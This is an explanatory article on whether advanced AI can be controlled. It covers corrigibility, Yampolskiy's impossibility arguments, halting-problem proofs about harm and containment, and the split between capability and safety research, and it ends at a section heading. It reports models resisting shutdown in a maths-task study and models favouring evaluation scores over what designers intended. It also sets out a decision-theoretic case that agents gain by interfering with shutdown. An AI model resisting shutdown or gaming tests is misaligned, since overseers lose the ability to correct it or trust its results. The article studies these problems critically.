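# Can advanced AI be controlled, and how is research effort divided between capability and control?

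## Background: the control problem and the two kinds of research

The control problem in artificial intelligence (AI) is the problem of ensuring that people can direct, correct or stop AI systems as those systems grow more capable. A chess program is easy to control because anyone can close it. Control is harder for advanced AI, which means systems that match or exceed skilled people across most intellectual work, including systems nobody has built yet. The most extreme case is superintelligence, a hypothetical AI far better than the best humans at nearly every intellectual task. The best models of late 2026 have overtaken human experts in parts of mathematics but still fall short of a good employee on some everyday work, so the problem concerns both present and future systems.

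### How a model acquires its aims

A conventional program follows instructions that its programmers wrote, but nobody writes out how a large AI model should do a task. Much of the control problem arises from this difference. The model is a neural network, made of layers of simple calculating units joined by connections, each with an adjustable strength, or weight. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey that more than 100 experts helped to produce, explains that developers feed the network examples and an algorithm adjusts the weights whenever the output is wrong.

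Training has two main stages. In pre-training, the network processes billions or trillions of pieces of text, images or sound; a language model mostly learns to predict the next word. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The result is a "base model" that has absorbed a great deal of information and will continue almost any text, whether useful or vile. In post-training, developers shape the model's behaviour by training it further on examples of good answers and by using reinforcement learning, which scores the model's outputs and strengthens the tendencies that produced the high-scoring ones. The scores may come from people who choose which of several answers they prefer, or from automatic checks, such as whether a mathematical answer is right or a program passes its tests.

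Developers choose the training examples and the scoring rule, but nobody writes an aim into the weights. Training keeps whatever internal machinery scores well, and different machinery can earn the same score. For example, one model may learn to write correct programs while another learns to make tests pass. Their results look the same as long as the tests are good, but can differ when a flawed test lets an incorrect program pass. Something like this already happens. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) lists, among the year's developments, a tendency in leading models to put a high score on an evaluation ahead of what their designers wanted.

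An AI system is aligned if it acts on the aims its developers or users intend without having to be forced. Developers have to infer alignment largely from behaviour, because looking inside the network does not settle whether a system is aligned. Müller (2020), in *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, observed that the programmer of a learned system does not really know which patterns in the data the system has used. Researchers have made progress since then, but Bengio and colleagues still described the inner workings of models as poorly understood.

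Most concern about control is about agents. An AI agent is a model together with software that gives it tools (a web browser, a command line, a memory) and runs it in a loop. The model proposes an action, the software carries it out and returns the result, and the model proposes the next action. The user supplies a goal and leaves the steps open. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, the AI company's account of how it uses its own model, Claude, describes a typical case. A routine upgrade had begun to crash tens of thousands of training jobs, and an engineer gave Claude a little text about the incident and access to the computing cluster. The agent tried one setting at a time, traced the crashes to an obscure debugging flag and confirmed a fix. This took about two hours, when it would normally take two to three days. The engineer did not approve each step. Agents are useful because they can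 work this way, but Bengio and colleagues note that it also makes it harder for people to step in before a failure does harm.

### The problem since Wiener

In 1960 the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), warned about the moral and technical consequences of automation in an article in *Science*. He argued that a machine that learns can exceed some of its designer's limits, which may make it dangerous as well as effective. His example was Arthur Samuel's draughts program, which had learned through play to beat Samuel. Speed adds to the danger, because people supervising a fast machine may react too late, like a driver who sees a wall but hits it before braking. Wiener wrote that where people cannot interfere effectively, they had better be sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we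 really desire".

Wiener's sentence covers both control and alignment. A badly chosen purpose is a minor problem if people can interfere and correct it, but otherwise the outcome depends on the purpose being right. Wiener did not foresee that developers would lose the ability to put a purpose in directly and would have to train for it without being sure that the training had worked.

In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good argued that a machine better than people at all intellectual work would also be better at designing machines, so it could design a still better one, and so on. He called this an "intelligence explosion". Good wrote that the first such machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) popularized the phrase "control problem". A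 2020 survey by Müller, meant partly to deflate non-issues, listed the fear that AI may end the era of human control on Earth among the questions that the technology raises.

Governments have since taken up the subject. Bengio and colleagues, whose report grew out of an international summit in 2023, define loss of control as a situation in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining it. They judged that existing systems lacked the capabilities for this but were improving in relevant areas, such as working without supervision. Their evidence was published before December 2025, and the field changes quickly, so this assessment may be out of date.

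Can research solve the control problem, and does enough effort go into solving it compared with making AI more capable? If control is impossible, more money for control research will achieve little, and the question becomes whether anyone should build advanced AI at all. If control is easy, almost any division of effort will do. The division matters most if the problem can be solved but only slowly, because highly capable AI may then be built before anyone knows how to control it.

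### The two kinds of research

Capability research is work that mainly enables AI systems to do more. Speeding up the code that trains a model is an example, since the same budget then buys more training. Anthropic tests each new Claude model on a small version of this task. The model receives code that trains a small AI and must make it run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 averaged roughly a threefold speed-up in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled human researcher needs four to eight hours to reach fourfold. Anthropic warns that these multiples depend heavily on how slow the starting code is, so comparing the models with each other and with the human is more informative than the 52-fold figure itself.

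Safety research is work whose main effect is to make AI systems understandable, aligned or controllable. One open problem is whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one, which matters because people may one day be less capable than the AI systems they supervise. To study this, researchers train a strong model on the imperfect judgements of a weak one. They then compare its performance with that of the weak model and with that of the strong model when trained on correct answers. The share of the gap between these two that the weakly supervised model closes measures how much weak supervision can achieve.

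Interpretability is the part of safety research that studies what happens inside a trained model, so that people can explain or predict its behaviour. In 2024, for instance, Anthropic researchers found a pattern of activity in one Claude model that corresponded to the Golden Gate Bridge. When they strengthened the pattern, the model mentioned the bridge even when answering unrelated questions.

Both kinds of research need compute, the computing power used to train, run and experiment on AI models. A pre-training run may use a hundred thousand chips, and a safety team also needs chips to repeat an experiment. A company has a limited number of chips, so those in use for one kind of research are unavailable for the other.

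### Where AI stands in late 2026

The most quoted measure of progress comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR measures how long tasks, mostly in software, take skilled people, and then has models attempt them. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it completes in half its attempts. The best horizon was about an hour in March 2025. On 20 November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, reported horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on a new and harder set of tasks. They found that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing about tenfold a year. If the trend held, horizons would reach around 270 hours, or nearly seven working weeks, by late 2027.

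That condition is far from certain, and the time horizon is easy to misread. A model with a 27-hour horizon fails half the time on tasks of that length. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that measuring a horizon at 99% reliability would require many more tasks, all of them very short. The trends at 50% and 80% reliability are similar, so METR expects higher levels to follow them. The estimated growth rate also depends on the choice of tasks. When METR (2026) revised its task set in January, its estimate of the doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89.

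A more serious limit is that a computer can check the answers to most of these tasks. Reinforcement learning works well on such tasks because the check supplies the score, but it gets much less feedback where success is vague or slow to show. METR's November update included some of these vaguer tasks. Models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

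Results on ordinary work are similar. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on real tasks from the research organisation Epoch AI, and none met the standard that Epoch expects of an employee. OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, from November 2026, estimates that agents inside the company finish 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. By this measure, agents succeed about half the time on tasks of a few hours, whereas METR puts that point at 27 hours. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, takes such data as proof that the well-known charts badly overstate what AI can do, and the criticism seems fair for everyday research work. But OpenAI's figure doubled in seven months, from 23% in March.

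AI has produced impressive results on problems whose answers can be checked. In November 2026, one of Anthropic's mathematicians announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, obtained with Claude. Mother Jones described the hypothesis as perhaps the most famous and important unresolved problem in mathematics.

AI also speeds up AI development, which bears most directly on control. METR's researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic and found that the benchmark scores of the company's models had risen about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR's best guess was that AI accounted for about 80% of the speed-up. Outsiders cannot check much of this because, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026),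 Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Mother Jones reported that OpenAI, which released richer data, found only a small increase in its own rate of progress on a similar metric. Some acceleration at Anthropic looks real, but its size is uncertain and it may not extend to other companies.

This is Good's loop with people still involved. In the full version, called recursive self-improvement, an AI system designs and builds its own successor without them. Even in the partial version, each model helps produce the next one sooner. Rodriguez points out in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that this leaves developers less time to verify that a model is safe before it starts work on its successor. Anthropic worries that the rare misalignment in present models could compound from one generation to the next until people lose control. Its chief executive,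 Dario Amodei, has called for a voluntary slowdown across the leading companies. OpenAI and Google DeepMind backed the call, while Nvidia's Jensen Huang and US President Donald Trump opposed it.

### The main camps

Views on the control problem fall into roughly four groups. Some people, including the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, think no amount of research will let people control a sufficiently capable AI. Others, many of them at AI companies, expect to solve the problem through steady empirical work, in which researchers test each model, find out what went wrong, fix it, and use the better model to help with the next. A third group considers the problem hard and unsolved, and wants more time. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *Quickly, There's No Time* that he has seen no plan that would make superintelligence likely to go well if someone builds it in 2027. Paul Christiano, an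 alignment researcher on OpenAI's board, wants a pause until alignment and security are in a much better state. The fourth group thinks control is the wrong goal, either because a perfectly obedient AI would give enormous power to whoever directs it, or because its members would rather build systems that people can trust without controlling them.

These camps overlap. Anthropic does as much empirical safety work as anyone, but it lists how alignment would fare under full recursive self-improvement among the things it is "least certain about".

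## What it would mean to control an advanced AI

The camps disagree partly because they mean different things by control. A guarantee that a superintelligence will never cause harm is a much stricter standard than an off switch that nearly always works. Roman Yampolskiy, who thinks control is impossible, demands the guarantee. In *On the Controllability of Artificial Intelligence* (2022), he merged dozens of published definitions into one question: how can humanity remain safely in control while benefiting from a superior form of intelligence? He also considers only the worst case, a superintelligence that keeps improving itself, because a method that worked there should work in easier cases.

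### Four kinds of control

Yampolskiy distinguishes four kinds of control, including explicit and implicit control, with the example of a passenger who tells a self-driving car, "Please stop the car!" Under explicit control, the car stops at once, even in the middle of a highway. The passenger has full authority, but a careless order can be fatal. Under implicit control, the car stops at the first safe opportunity, perhaps on the shoulder. This is safer, and the passenger gives up only a little authority by letting the car judge what counts as safe.

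Under aligned control, the car guesses that the passenger wants a toilet and drives on to the next rest stop. This is convenient if the guess is right, but if the passenger is about to be sick, the car spends several minutes ignoring a plain order to stop. Under delegated control, the passenger gives no order, and the car stops at a gym because a workout would do the passenger good. The passenger may end up healthier but has no say in where the car stops.

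Yampolskiy concludes that people can trade control for safety but cannot have all of both: "Humanity is either protected or respected, but not both." The conflict is real, because a car that never stops in a dangerous place must sometimes refuse an order to stop, however it is engineered. But the conflict arises only when an order is dangerous, and most orders to stop a car are not. Yampolskiy allows for a middle point at which a system is very useful and poses only a limited risk, but he doesn't think that is good enough for a superintelligence.

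His case against delegated control is weaker. He argues that a superintelligent adviser would have to hold different values from ours, since one with the same values would be of little use. This doesn't follow, because a ship's pilot who wants exactly what the captain wants is still useful for knowing where the rocks are.

The car example also has only one person giving orders. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) points out that the developer of an agent, the organisation that deploys it, its operator and its user may all have a claim on what it does. Their interests can conflict, so anyone who wants people to be in control has to say which people. Yampolskiy similarly argues that if any random user can direct an AI, its makers are not controlling it.

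### The order to disobey

Yampolskiy also offers a short proof that explicit control can never be complete. Suppose someone gives an explicitly controlled AI the order "Disobey!" If the AI obeys, it is disobeying, and if it disobeys, it has also failed to follow an order, so either way it is out of control. He modelled the argument on the liar paradox ("This sentence is false") and on Gödel's incompleteness theorem, whose proof uses a self-referential sentence to show that some mathematical statements cannot be proved within a given system.

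The paradox depends on the order applying to itself. If "Disobey my next order" is followed by "Turn left", the car can comply by going straight on. *On Controllability of AI* (Yampolskiy, 2020), an earlier version of the paper, also gives the order as "disobey my orders", which is paradoxical only if it counts as one of those orders. On that reading, the logic is sound and no behaviour counts as compliance. So neither a machine nor a person can obey every sentence that has the form of an order.

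We can learn very little about ordinary orders from the paradoxical order "Disobey this order." Whether a car has complied with "Stop the car" depends on whether it is still moving, but whether it has complied with "Disobey this order" depends only on whether it has complied, so no fact about the world can settle it. The person who gave the paradoxical order wanted no particular outcome and so has lost nothing by not getting one. A designer could avoid the paradox by requiring the AI to follow every order that some behaviour would satisfy, and to ask what the speaker meant by any other order.

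Gödel's theorem matters because its consequences reach well beyond one odd sentence. For example, a consistent system strong enough for arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency, and mathematicians had badly wanted such a proof. Yampolskiy does not show that "Disobey!" has any such consequence for orders people care about. Lawyers know the same puzzle as a law that reads "Do not obey this law", which gives no reason to doubt that the police can enforce a speed limit. Suber's *Other Selected Paradoxes and Reflexivities in Law* covers the liar among many other legal paradoxes. A reader of von Wendt and Ellen's summary of Yampolskiy's paper seems right to object that arguments like this one depend on fringe meanings of words, and that Yampolskiy dismisses everything between the two extremes of control without support.

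Suppose someone orders an AI to "Ignore everything anyone tells you from now on." The order doesn't contradict itself, and an AI that follows it is beyond control from then on. An AI therefore can't obey every order it receives over time if an early order rules out a later one, and designers have to decide which order wins. If they want to keep control, no order should be able to remove people's ability to correct the system.

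### Containment, alignment and corrigibility

That ability depends partly on whether the system accepts correction and shutdown, a property called corrigibility. Corrigibility differs from alignment, which concerns the aims a system acts on, and from containment, which limits what the system can reach, for instance by cutting off its internet access. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) lists four conditions for corrigibility that Nate Soares and colleagues set out in 2015. A corrigible system tolerates or helps its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off, and it does not manipulate or deceive them. It also tends to repair safety measures that break, and it preserves the programmers' ability to correct it as it changes. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* distinguishes a corrigible system, which defers to people with legitimate authority, from a submissive one, which follows any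 instruction, including malicious ones.

A system can have one of these properties and lack another. A model on a disconnected computer is contained, but if it is misaligned, the code it writes may do harm once somebody copies that code to another machine. An agent is misaligned if it has learned to make tests pass when its developers wanted correct programs. If it stops when told and lets engineers retrain it, it is corrigible, and they can probably fix the mistake.

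Researchers have also observed models that do the task they were given but resist shutdown. Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues (2026) asked thirteen leading models to solve a list of maths problems, running a command to fetch each new one. Partway through, the models learned that running the command again would trigger a script to shut them down. The researchers counted a model as resisting if it answered later problems anyway. Thorstad reports that the three most capable models (OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, and Grok 4) resisted between 88% and 95% of the time. Telling the models to comply with shutdown cut the rate to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4 still resisted 2% of the time when told that shutdown took priority over any other instruction.

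Thorstad warns against reading too much into this. It was one study of one task, nothing harmful was at stake, and most of the resistance came from one model. Researchers at Google DeepMind eliminated the resistance in three leading models by explaining that the way to shut down was to keep running the command. Much of the resistance therefore probably came from unclear instructions, and the results are little evidence of whether a model would resist when a catastrophe was at stake. Still, most people would expect an off switch to work without carefully worded instructions.

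There is also a theoretical reason to expect resistance. The philosopher Elliott Thornley studied agents that can influence whether someone presses their shutdown button. In a simple version of the problem, an agent assigns a value U to the outcome it expects if it keeps running, and P to the outcome if it shuts down. If the agent leaves the button alone, someone presses it with probability g. If it interferes, the probability falls to f. Leaving the button alone is worth gP + (1 − g)U and interfering is worth fP + (1 − f)U, so interfering is better by

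(g − f)(U − P).

This is positive whenever U is greater than P. For example, an agent might score one point per problem and expect to solve ten more if it keeps running. If interference cuts the chance of shutdown from 50% to 10%, its expected score rises from five to nine. If P is greater than U, the agent does best by getting the button pressed. It is indifferent only if U and P are equal. Thornley proved a more general version that does not require the agent to put numbers on outcomes.

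The proof assumes that the agent does not intrinsically care whether it has tampered with the button. Thorstad notes that some natural solutions reject this assumption, and gives the example of his dog, which drops something disgusting from its mouth when he asks. The dog would rather eat it, but can prefer to drop it once he has asked. *The Veto Variable* (2026) describes another solution, proposed by Thornley, in which the agent has no preference between running for a shorter or a longer time. Thorstad objects that technical solutions of this sort make models perform considerably worse.

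Nobody has yet shown how to build an agent that stays indifferent to correction. Paul Christiano is more hopeful, arguing that if training rewards deference and penalises avoiding shutdown, corrigibility may reinforce itself, so that a roughly corrigible system becomes more corrigible. *The Veto Variable* finds no result that settles the question.

Corrigibility is hardest to picture in a superintelligence, which would have to accept limits that it could overcome. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026) considers two ways this might happen. The system might value accepting the limits, which would mean its developers had already solved a large part of alignment. Or the limits might hold however capable the system is, which no one has demonstrated. So although alignment, corrigibility and containment can exist separately in current models, a superintelligence may not be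 corrigible unless it is also aligned or contained.

### Does alignment have a target?

Alignment may have a more basic problem, which bears on what control means. In *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (November 2026), Gerrit Großmann of the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence argues that alignment is not well defined, because nobody can say precisely what an aligned system is aligned to. Großmann also argues that where someone does define alignment, no one can guarantee it in general, and that even aligned systems could harm society through their interactions.

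Großmann first argues that alignment cannot be judged by results. Suppose an AI system had invented the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2000. People at the time would have been pleased. If Transformers later did severe harm, judging by results would mean calling the system misaligned after the fact, although nothing about it had changed. He concludes that a test of alignment needs a target set in advance, and he finds three difficulties in setting one.

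The normative difficulty is deciding what an AI should aim for. People's values differ and conflict, and even one person's wishes can be inconsistent. *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) showed that an AI aligned with someone's instructions may behave quite differently from one aligned with their intentions, preferences, interests or values. The car that stops on the highway follows instructions, while the car that drives to the gym serves what it judges to be the passenger's interests.

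The epistemic difficulty is finding out what people want and what an action will lead to. Behaviour is incomplete evidence of what someone values, and an AI may also lack facts about the world. In Großmann's example, an AI helps a drug company improve how a protein binds. A pathogen that relies on a closely related interaction then turns up, and the same work could help someone cause harm. The example fits poorly with his own rule that people should judge a system by what was knowable at the time, because under that rule the system was aligned and merely ignorant, as its users were.

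The dynamic difficulty is that the values an AI system should be aligned with change over time. Views that were common a few decades ago are now unacceptable to many people, and AI systems may also change what people value. For example, if everyone works with AI agents, people may grow more willing to let them act on their own. People could then judge a system to be aligned because it had changed their values.

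These difficulties are serious if the target is "human values" in general. They matter much less for a target such as "stop when an authorised person says so", though someone still has to decide who is authorised. Großmann accepts that developers can meet narrow, well-specified objectives under restricted conditions. If the target changes, corrigibility becomes more important, because people will need to keep updating the system.

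Gabriel and Keeling (2025), in *A Matter of Principle?*, reply to the normative difficulty. They agree that people in a pluralistic society will not settle on one set of values, and propose aligning AI with principles that come out of a fair process. Their reason is that developers owe a justification to everyone an AI affects, and cannot justify its behavior to a third party by saying that it did what its user intended. *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation* (2026) explains that they treat alignment as a relationship among four parties: the AI, the user, the developer and society. This reveals failures that a focus on the user's intentions can miss, such as a system that serves its developer at the user's expense.

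One candidate for a fair process is the veil of ignorance, in which people choose principles without knowing what position they will hold. *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems* (Weidinger, McKee and colleagues, 2023) tested it in five studies with 2,508 participants. People behind the veil were more likely than people who knew their position to choose principles that put the worst-off first, and to endorse them on reflection. So the process can work for a simple choice on a small scale.

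Großmann finds this more plausible than assuming one correct set of values, but argues that it only replaces the problem of finding the right values with that of defining a fair process. In *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects*, Steingrüber and Baum (2025) describe some of the difficulties with a democratic process. Its supporters cannot just assume that it will produce better principles than experts would, and they have to show that it prevents illegitimate coercion. Steingrüber and Baum suspect that neither experts nor the public will be enough alone.

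Großmann is right that the problem has moved, but it may well have become easier, since people who disagree bitterly about taxes often accept the same election result. A fair process helps much less with the epistemic difficulty, because someone still has to work out what an agreed principle requires in a particular case. The process can handle changing values if people repeat it and the AI lets them install the new principles.

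### A ladder of demands

Whether anyone can solve the control problem depends on how much control they demand, and these demands can be ranked from strictest to weakest.

The strictest standard of control would require a general method that can take any AI system and prove whether it will behave safely in every situation. No such method can exist because the question is undecidable, meaning that no single procedure can answer it correctly for every possible system.

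A proof about one particular system is less demanding, and sometimes easy. Yampolskiy accepts that a fixed program for playing tic-tac-toe is fully controllable, since people can verify its code. Großmann likewise notes that worst-case results do not mean every restricted system is hard to check. Nobody has such a proof for a large AI model, which can receive a practically unlimited range of inputs. The proof would also need an exact definition of safe behaviour, so his questions about the target apply here too.

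Developers can settle for a conditional guarantee. The Guaranteed Safe AI proposal combines a model of the world, a specification of what is safe and a program that checks the AI against both. Its guarantee holds if the model and the specification are right. This looks achievable for a robot arm in a cage, where a few measurements describe most of what matters. But Großmann considers it a very strong assumption that a model of the world could be accurate enough for an agent on the open internet.

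A weaker demand might accept that the system will make mistakes, as long as people can notice and correct them in time. This requires corrigibility but no proof. Current models meet this demand much of the time, but the shutdown experiments show that they do not do so reliably. Meeting it with a superintelligence is an open problem.

The least demanding standard of control is a sufficiently low rate of catastrophic failure. Yampolskiy rejects this standard for superintelligence because he thinks control would have to last forever. Even for less capable systems, it is demanding. If people give AI agents a billion tasks and want at most a 1% chance of any catastrophe, the failure rate can be at most about one in 100 billion tasks. Testing alone cannot establish a rate that low. When a run of tests produces no failures, the usual 95% upper limit on the failure rate is three divided by the number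 of tests, so developers would need about 300 billion realistic tests without a failure.

Several safeguards together could reach such a rate. Suppose a model attempts something catastrophic once in a million tasks, containment fails to block one attempt in a thousand, and people fail to stop one in a hundred of those that get through. The combined rate is one in 100 billion, and developers can test each figure separately. But multiplying the figures is valid only if the safeguards fail independently. That may be a fair assumption when failures are accidents. A capable system that is trying to get past its safeguards could defeat all of them at once, which could bring the combined rate close to one in a million, the rate of attempts.

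## Proofs that control cannot be guaranteed, and what they establish

Nobody can meet the strictest of these demands, a general method that proves, for every AI system, whether it will behave safely. The reason goes back to Alan Turing's 1936 proof that no program can tell, for every program, whether that program will ever finish. Other researchers have since extended his result to whether an AI system will cause harm or is aligned, or have proved that some safety checks would take impossibly long. Some of them conclude that advanced AI can never be safe.

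A proof that control cannot be guaranteed for every possible program may not apply to the programs people choose to build. A problem that is hard in the worst case may be easy in typical cases. Approximate safety may also be achievable even if nobody can guarantee exact safety.

### From halting to harm

Some programs halt, such as one that adds two numbers, and others run forever. A program that checks each even number above 2 in turn, and halts at the first one that is not the sum of two primes, will halt only if Goldbach's conjecture of 1742 is false. A tool that could determine whether any given program halts would therefore settle Goldbach's conjecture and many other mathematical questions.

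Turing proved by contradiction that no such tool exists. Suppose a program Halt(P, I) always reports correctly whether program P halts on input I. We could then write a program called Contrary, which takes the text of any program P and uses Halt to check whether P halts when given its own text. Contrary runs for ever if Halt reports that P halts, and stops if Halt reports that P runs for ever. When Contrary is given its own text, it therefore does the opposite of what Halt reports it will do. This contradicts the assumption that Halt is always correct, so Halt cannot exist, and the halting problem is undecidable.

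The proof uses self-reference, as Yampolskiy's order "Disobey!" does. But Turing's result matters for questions that people care about, because many of them contain the halting problem in disguise. Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2016), in *Superintelligence cannot be contained*, an article whose final version appeared in 2021, proved this for the question of whether a program will harm people. They assumed a best case in which someone has already defined harm precisely. Let Harm(R, D) be a program that always reports correctly whether running program R on input D would harm people. The proof that Harm cannot exist has four steps:

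1. Take any program T and input I. T only computes and has no contact with the outside world, so running it cannot hurt anyone.
2. Write a program HaltHarm(T, I), which runs T on I and then calls HarmHumans(), a routine that harms people.
3. If T halts on I, HaltHarm goes on to harm people. If T runs for ever, HaltHarm never gets as far as the harmful routine.
4. Harm(HaltHarm, (T, I)) would therefore reveal whether T halts on I. Since this works for every T and I, Harm would solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

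Alfonseca and colleagues move from harm to containment by defining a control program that calls Harm(R, D), blocks R if the answer is yes and lets it run if the answer is no. The control program cannot work without Harm. To apply the result to a superintelligence, they assume that it can simulate any other program, that its input can be as complex as the state of the world, and that it has at least one operation that harms people. They conclude that containing it is impossible.

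The theorem is sound, but it concerns an unusual kind of containment. A prison contains people by limiting what they can reach, without predicting what each of them would do outside. The theorem's control program must instead stop every harmful program and let every harmless one run. A control program that may block some harmless programs is easy to write. It could block everything, or run only those programs that come with a proof of harmlessness, and either way no harmful program would run. The theorem does not establish how many useful systems such a cautious program would have to block, which is what matters most in practice.

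Caution has almost no downside in the case of HaltHarm. Anyone who reads the code will see the call to HarmHumans() and refuse to run it, whether or not T halts. Real AI systems are harder to judge because their harmful actions are not labeled. An agent uses the same command to send a harmless email and a disastrous one. The proof does not address this serious difficulty because it assumes a perfect definition of harm.

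The theorem also applies to ordinary computers. Alfonseca and colleagues point out that nobody can prove that opening an app on a phone won't start a chain of events ending in nuclear war, yet people still use their phones. They doubt that the same "practical safety" extends to a superintelligence, whose behaviour is harder to predict because it learns, but they accept that nobody can settle this with computability theory. The theorem therefore gives no reason to think that a superintelligence is more dangerous than a phone.

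To show how difficult such problems get, they describe busy beavers, the simple programs that write the most symbols before halting among all programs with the same number of internal states. The five-state champion writes 4,098 symbols in 47,176,870 steps, while the six-state record in 2016 was more than 10¹⁸²⁶⁷ symbols. They argue that if such small programs are so hard to inspect, a superintelligence must be harder. More encouragingly, in 2024 an online collaboration produced a computer-checked proof that no five-state program runs for longer than the champion and then halts, which required determining for each five-state program whether it halts. Undecidability rules out a single method that works for programs of every size, but people can still settle particular cases with a mixture of methods.

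### What Rice's theorem covers

In 1953 the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice proved that the same limit applies to properties other than harm. Rice's theorem covers properties of what a program does, meaning the output it gives for each input. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no procedure can decide, for every program, whether the program has that property. Examples include "never prints a phone number" and "always gives the right answer." The proof resembles the one for harm. It uses a program that first runs T and then does something that gives it the property or takes it away.

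Alfonseca and colleagues infer that nobody can decide whether an arbitrary machine is superintelligent, so people may not even know when one has arrived. Fox (2024), in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, objects that Rice's theorem covers only what a machine does, not how it does it. For example, anyone can check whether a program has ten states by counting them. Fox suspects that intelligence also depends on how a machine works, because speed is part of it, in which case Rice's theorem does not apply to intelligence. If ChatGPT took a year to answer each question, people would probably not call it intelligent, however good the answers were.

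Some questions about how programs work are undecidable too, so it doesn't follow that anyone can decide whether a machine is intelligent. Fox's point about Rice's theorem also doesn't affect the proof about harm, which relies directly on the halting problem. But speed matters for safety in another way, because if a program must answer within a known time, a checker can run it in isolation until the time is up and see what it does. The halting problem then no longer prevents the check.

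### Alignment by construction

In *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024) accept that no verifier can decide for every AI model whether it is aligned. If there were one, somebody could build a model that contains a copy of the verifier, runs it on itself and then does the opposite of what it predicts. Since developers don't have to build such a model, they propose starting from a few components that have been proved to be aligned and combining them only in ways that preserve the property. In the same way, anyone can produce endlessly many even numbers by adding even numbers, without testing the results.

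One example is a model that outputs its confidence that a picture shows a cat. The number should lie between 0 and 1, but the network might produce 1.3. If a final step forces every number into the right range, the requirement holds whatever the rest of the network does. A more ambitious version adds a judge, a program that checks each input and output and approves or rejects the output. Whenever the judge rejects an output, the system substitutes a stock reply that the judge is certain to approve. Every final output then satisfies the judge, but the system needs more computation and gives some useless answers.

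The existence of infinitely many systems of this kind means little by itself, since infinitely many programs also print "Hello" and stop. The guarantee is only as reliable as the judge. Forcing a confidence score into the right range does not make it accurate, and a judge that could recognise a subtly flawed program or a dangerous plan would itself have to be very capable. Melo and colleagues say that defining the judge is the main difficulty in practice.

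The judge also can do nothing about a system that never produces an output. A neural network with a fixed number of layers always finishes a single pass, and developers cap the length of a language model's answers so that it cannot write for ever. But an agent's loop may never end. Melo and colleagues therefore want every system to reach a final state within a limited number of steps. A simple counter could enforce this, or training could penalise a system for running too long.

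If a system always halts and its inputs have a limited size, its alignment is decidable, because a checker could in principle try every input. In practice there are far too many to try. A vocabulary of 100,000 word pieces allows 10¹⁰⁰ different prompts of twenty pieces, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Melo and colleagues admit that a decidable question may still take too long to answer, and suggest designing systems with perhaps 32 final states, few enough for specialists to examine each one.

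They also admit that halting does not make a system aligned. HaltHarm, for example, does harm exactly when T halts, so if T is certain to halt, HaltHarm is certain to harm people. The halting requirement only makes it possible for a checker to find this out. An agent can meet the requirement by sending a disastrous email and then stopping, or by starting another program with no time limit just before its own time runs out. A judge that examines outputs one at a time may also approve every step of a harmful plan.

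A time limit is still useful because it caps how much an agent can do before people check its work. But a strict limit rules out long tasks, which are among the most valuable things agents do.

### Questions that take too long to answer

Every real computer has a finite memory, so in principle a large enough second computer could answer any question about what the first will do, but this could take too long to be practical. A problem is NP-complete if a proposed solution is quick to check and a fast method for finding solutions would also give a fast method for thousands of other problems that seem hard. No known method solves every case of such a problem in a reasonable time.

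Checking neural networks is a problem of this kind. Großmann cites a 2017 proof by Katz and colleagues that verifying even simple properties is NP-complete for ReLU networks, a common type in which each unit either passes on the number it receives or outputs zero. If every unit stayed in one of these two modes, the network would be a simple formula and easy to check. But 300 units have 2³⁰⁰ combinations of modes, or about 10⁹⁰, and in the worst case a checker may have to go through a large share of them. Großmann also cites Bergsträßer and colleagues (2026), who proved that checking is even harder for a simplified version of the design behind language models, because the memory needed can grow exponentially with the size of the problem.

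A problem that is hard in the worst case can still be easy most of the time. The standard example is satisfiability, which asks whether some choice of true and false for each variable makes a logical formula true. In 1971 it became the first problem proved to be NP-complete, and a formula with a million variables has 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ possible choices. Yet engineers routinely use programs called satisfiability solvers on formulas from chip design with hundreds of thousands of variables, and sometimes millions. When a solver reaches a contradiction, it identifies the few choices that caused it and adds a rule against combining them again. Formulas from engineering have a lot of structure, so a single rule can eliminate a huge number of combinations. Solvers still fail on much smaller formulas that lack this structure, and on formulas that encode the task of breaking a good cipher.

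NP-completeness alone therefore doesn't show that checking an AI system is hopeless. Katz and colleagues themselves built a tool, Reluplex, that proved properties of 300-unit networks for avoiding aircraft collisions. Large language models are much harder to check, both because they are larger and because of how they are made. Chip designers can change a design that is hard to check, whereas training selects for performance and may produce a network with little structure that a solver could use.

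### How much error the Alignment Trap allows

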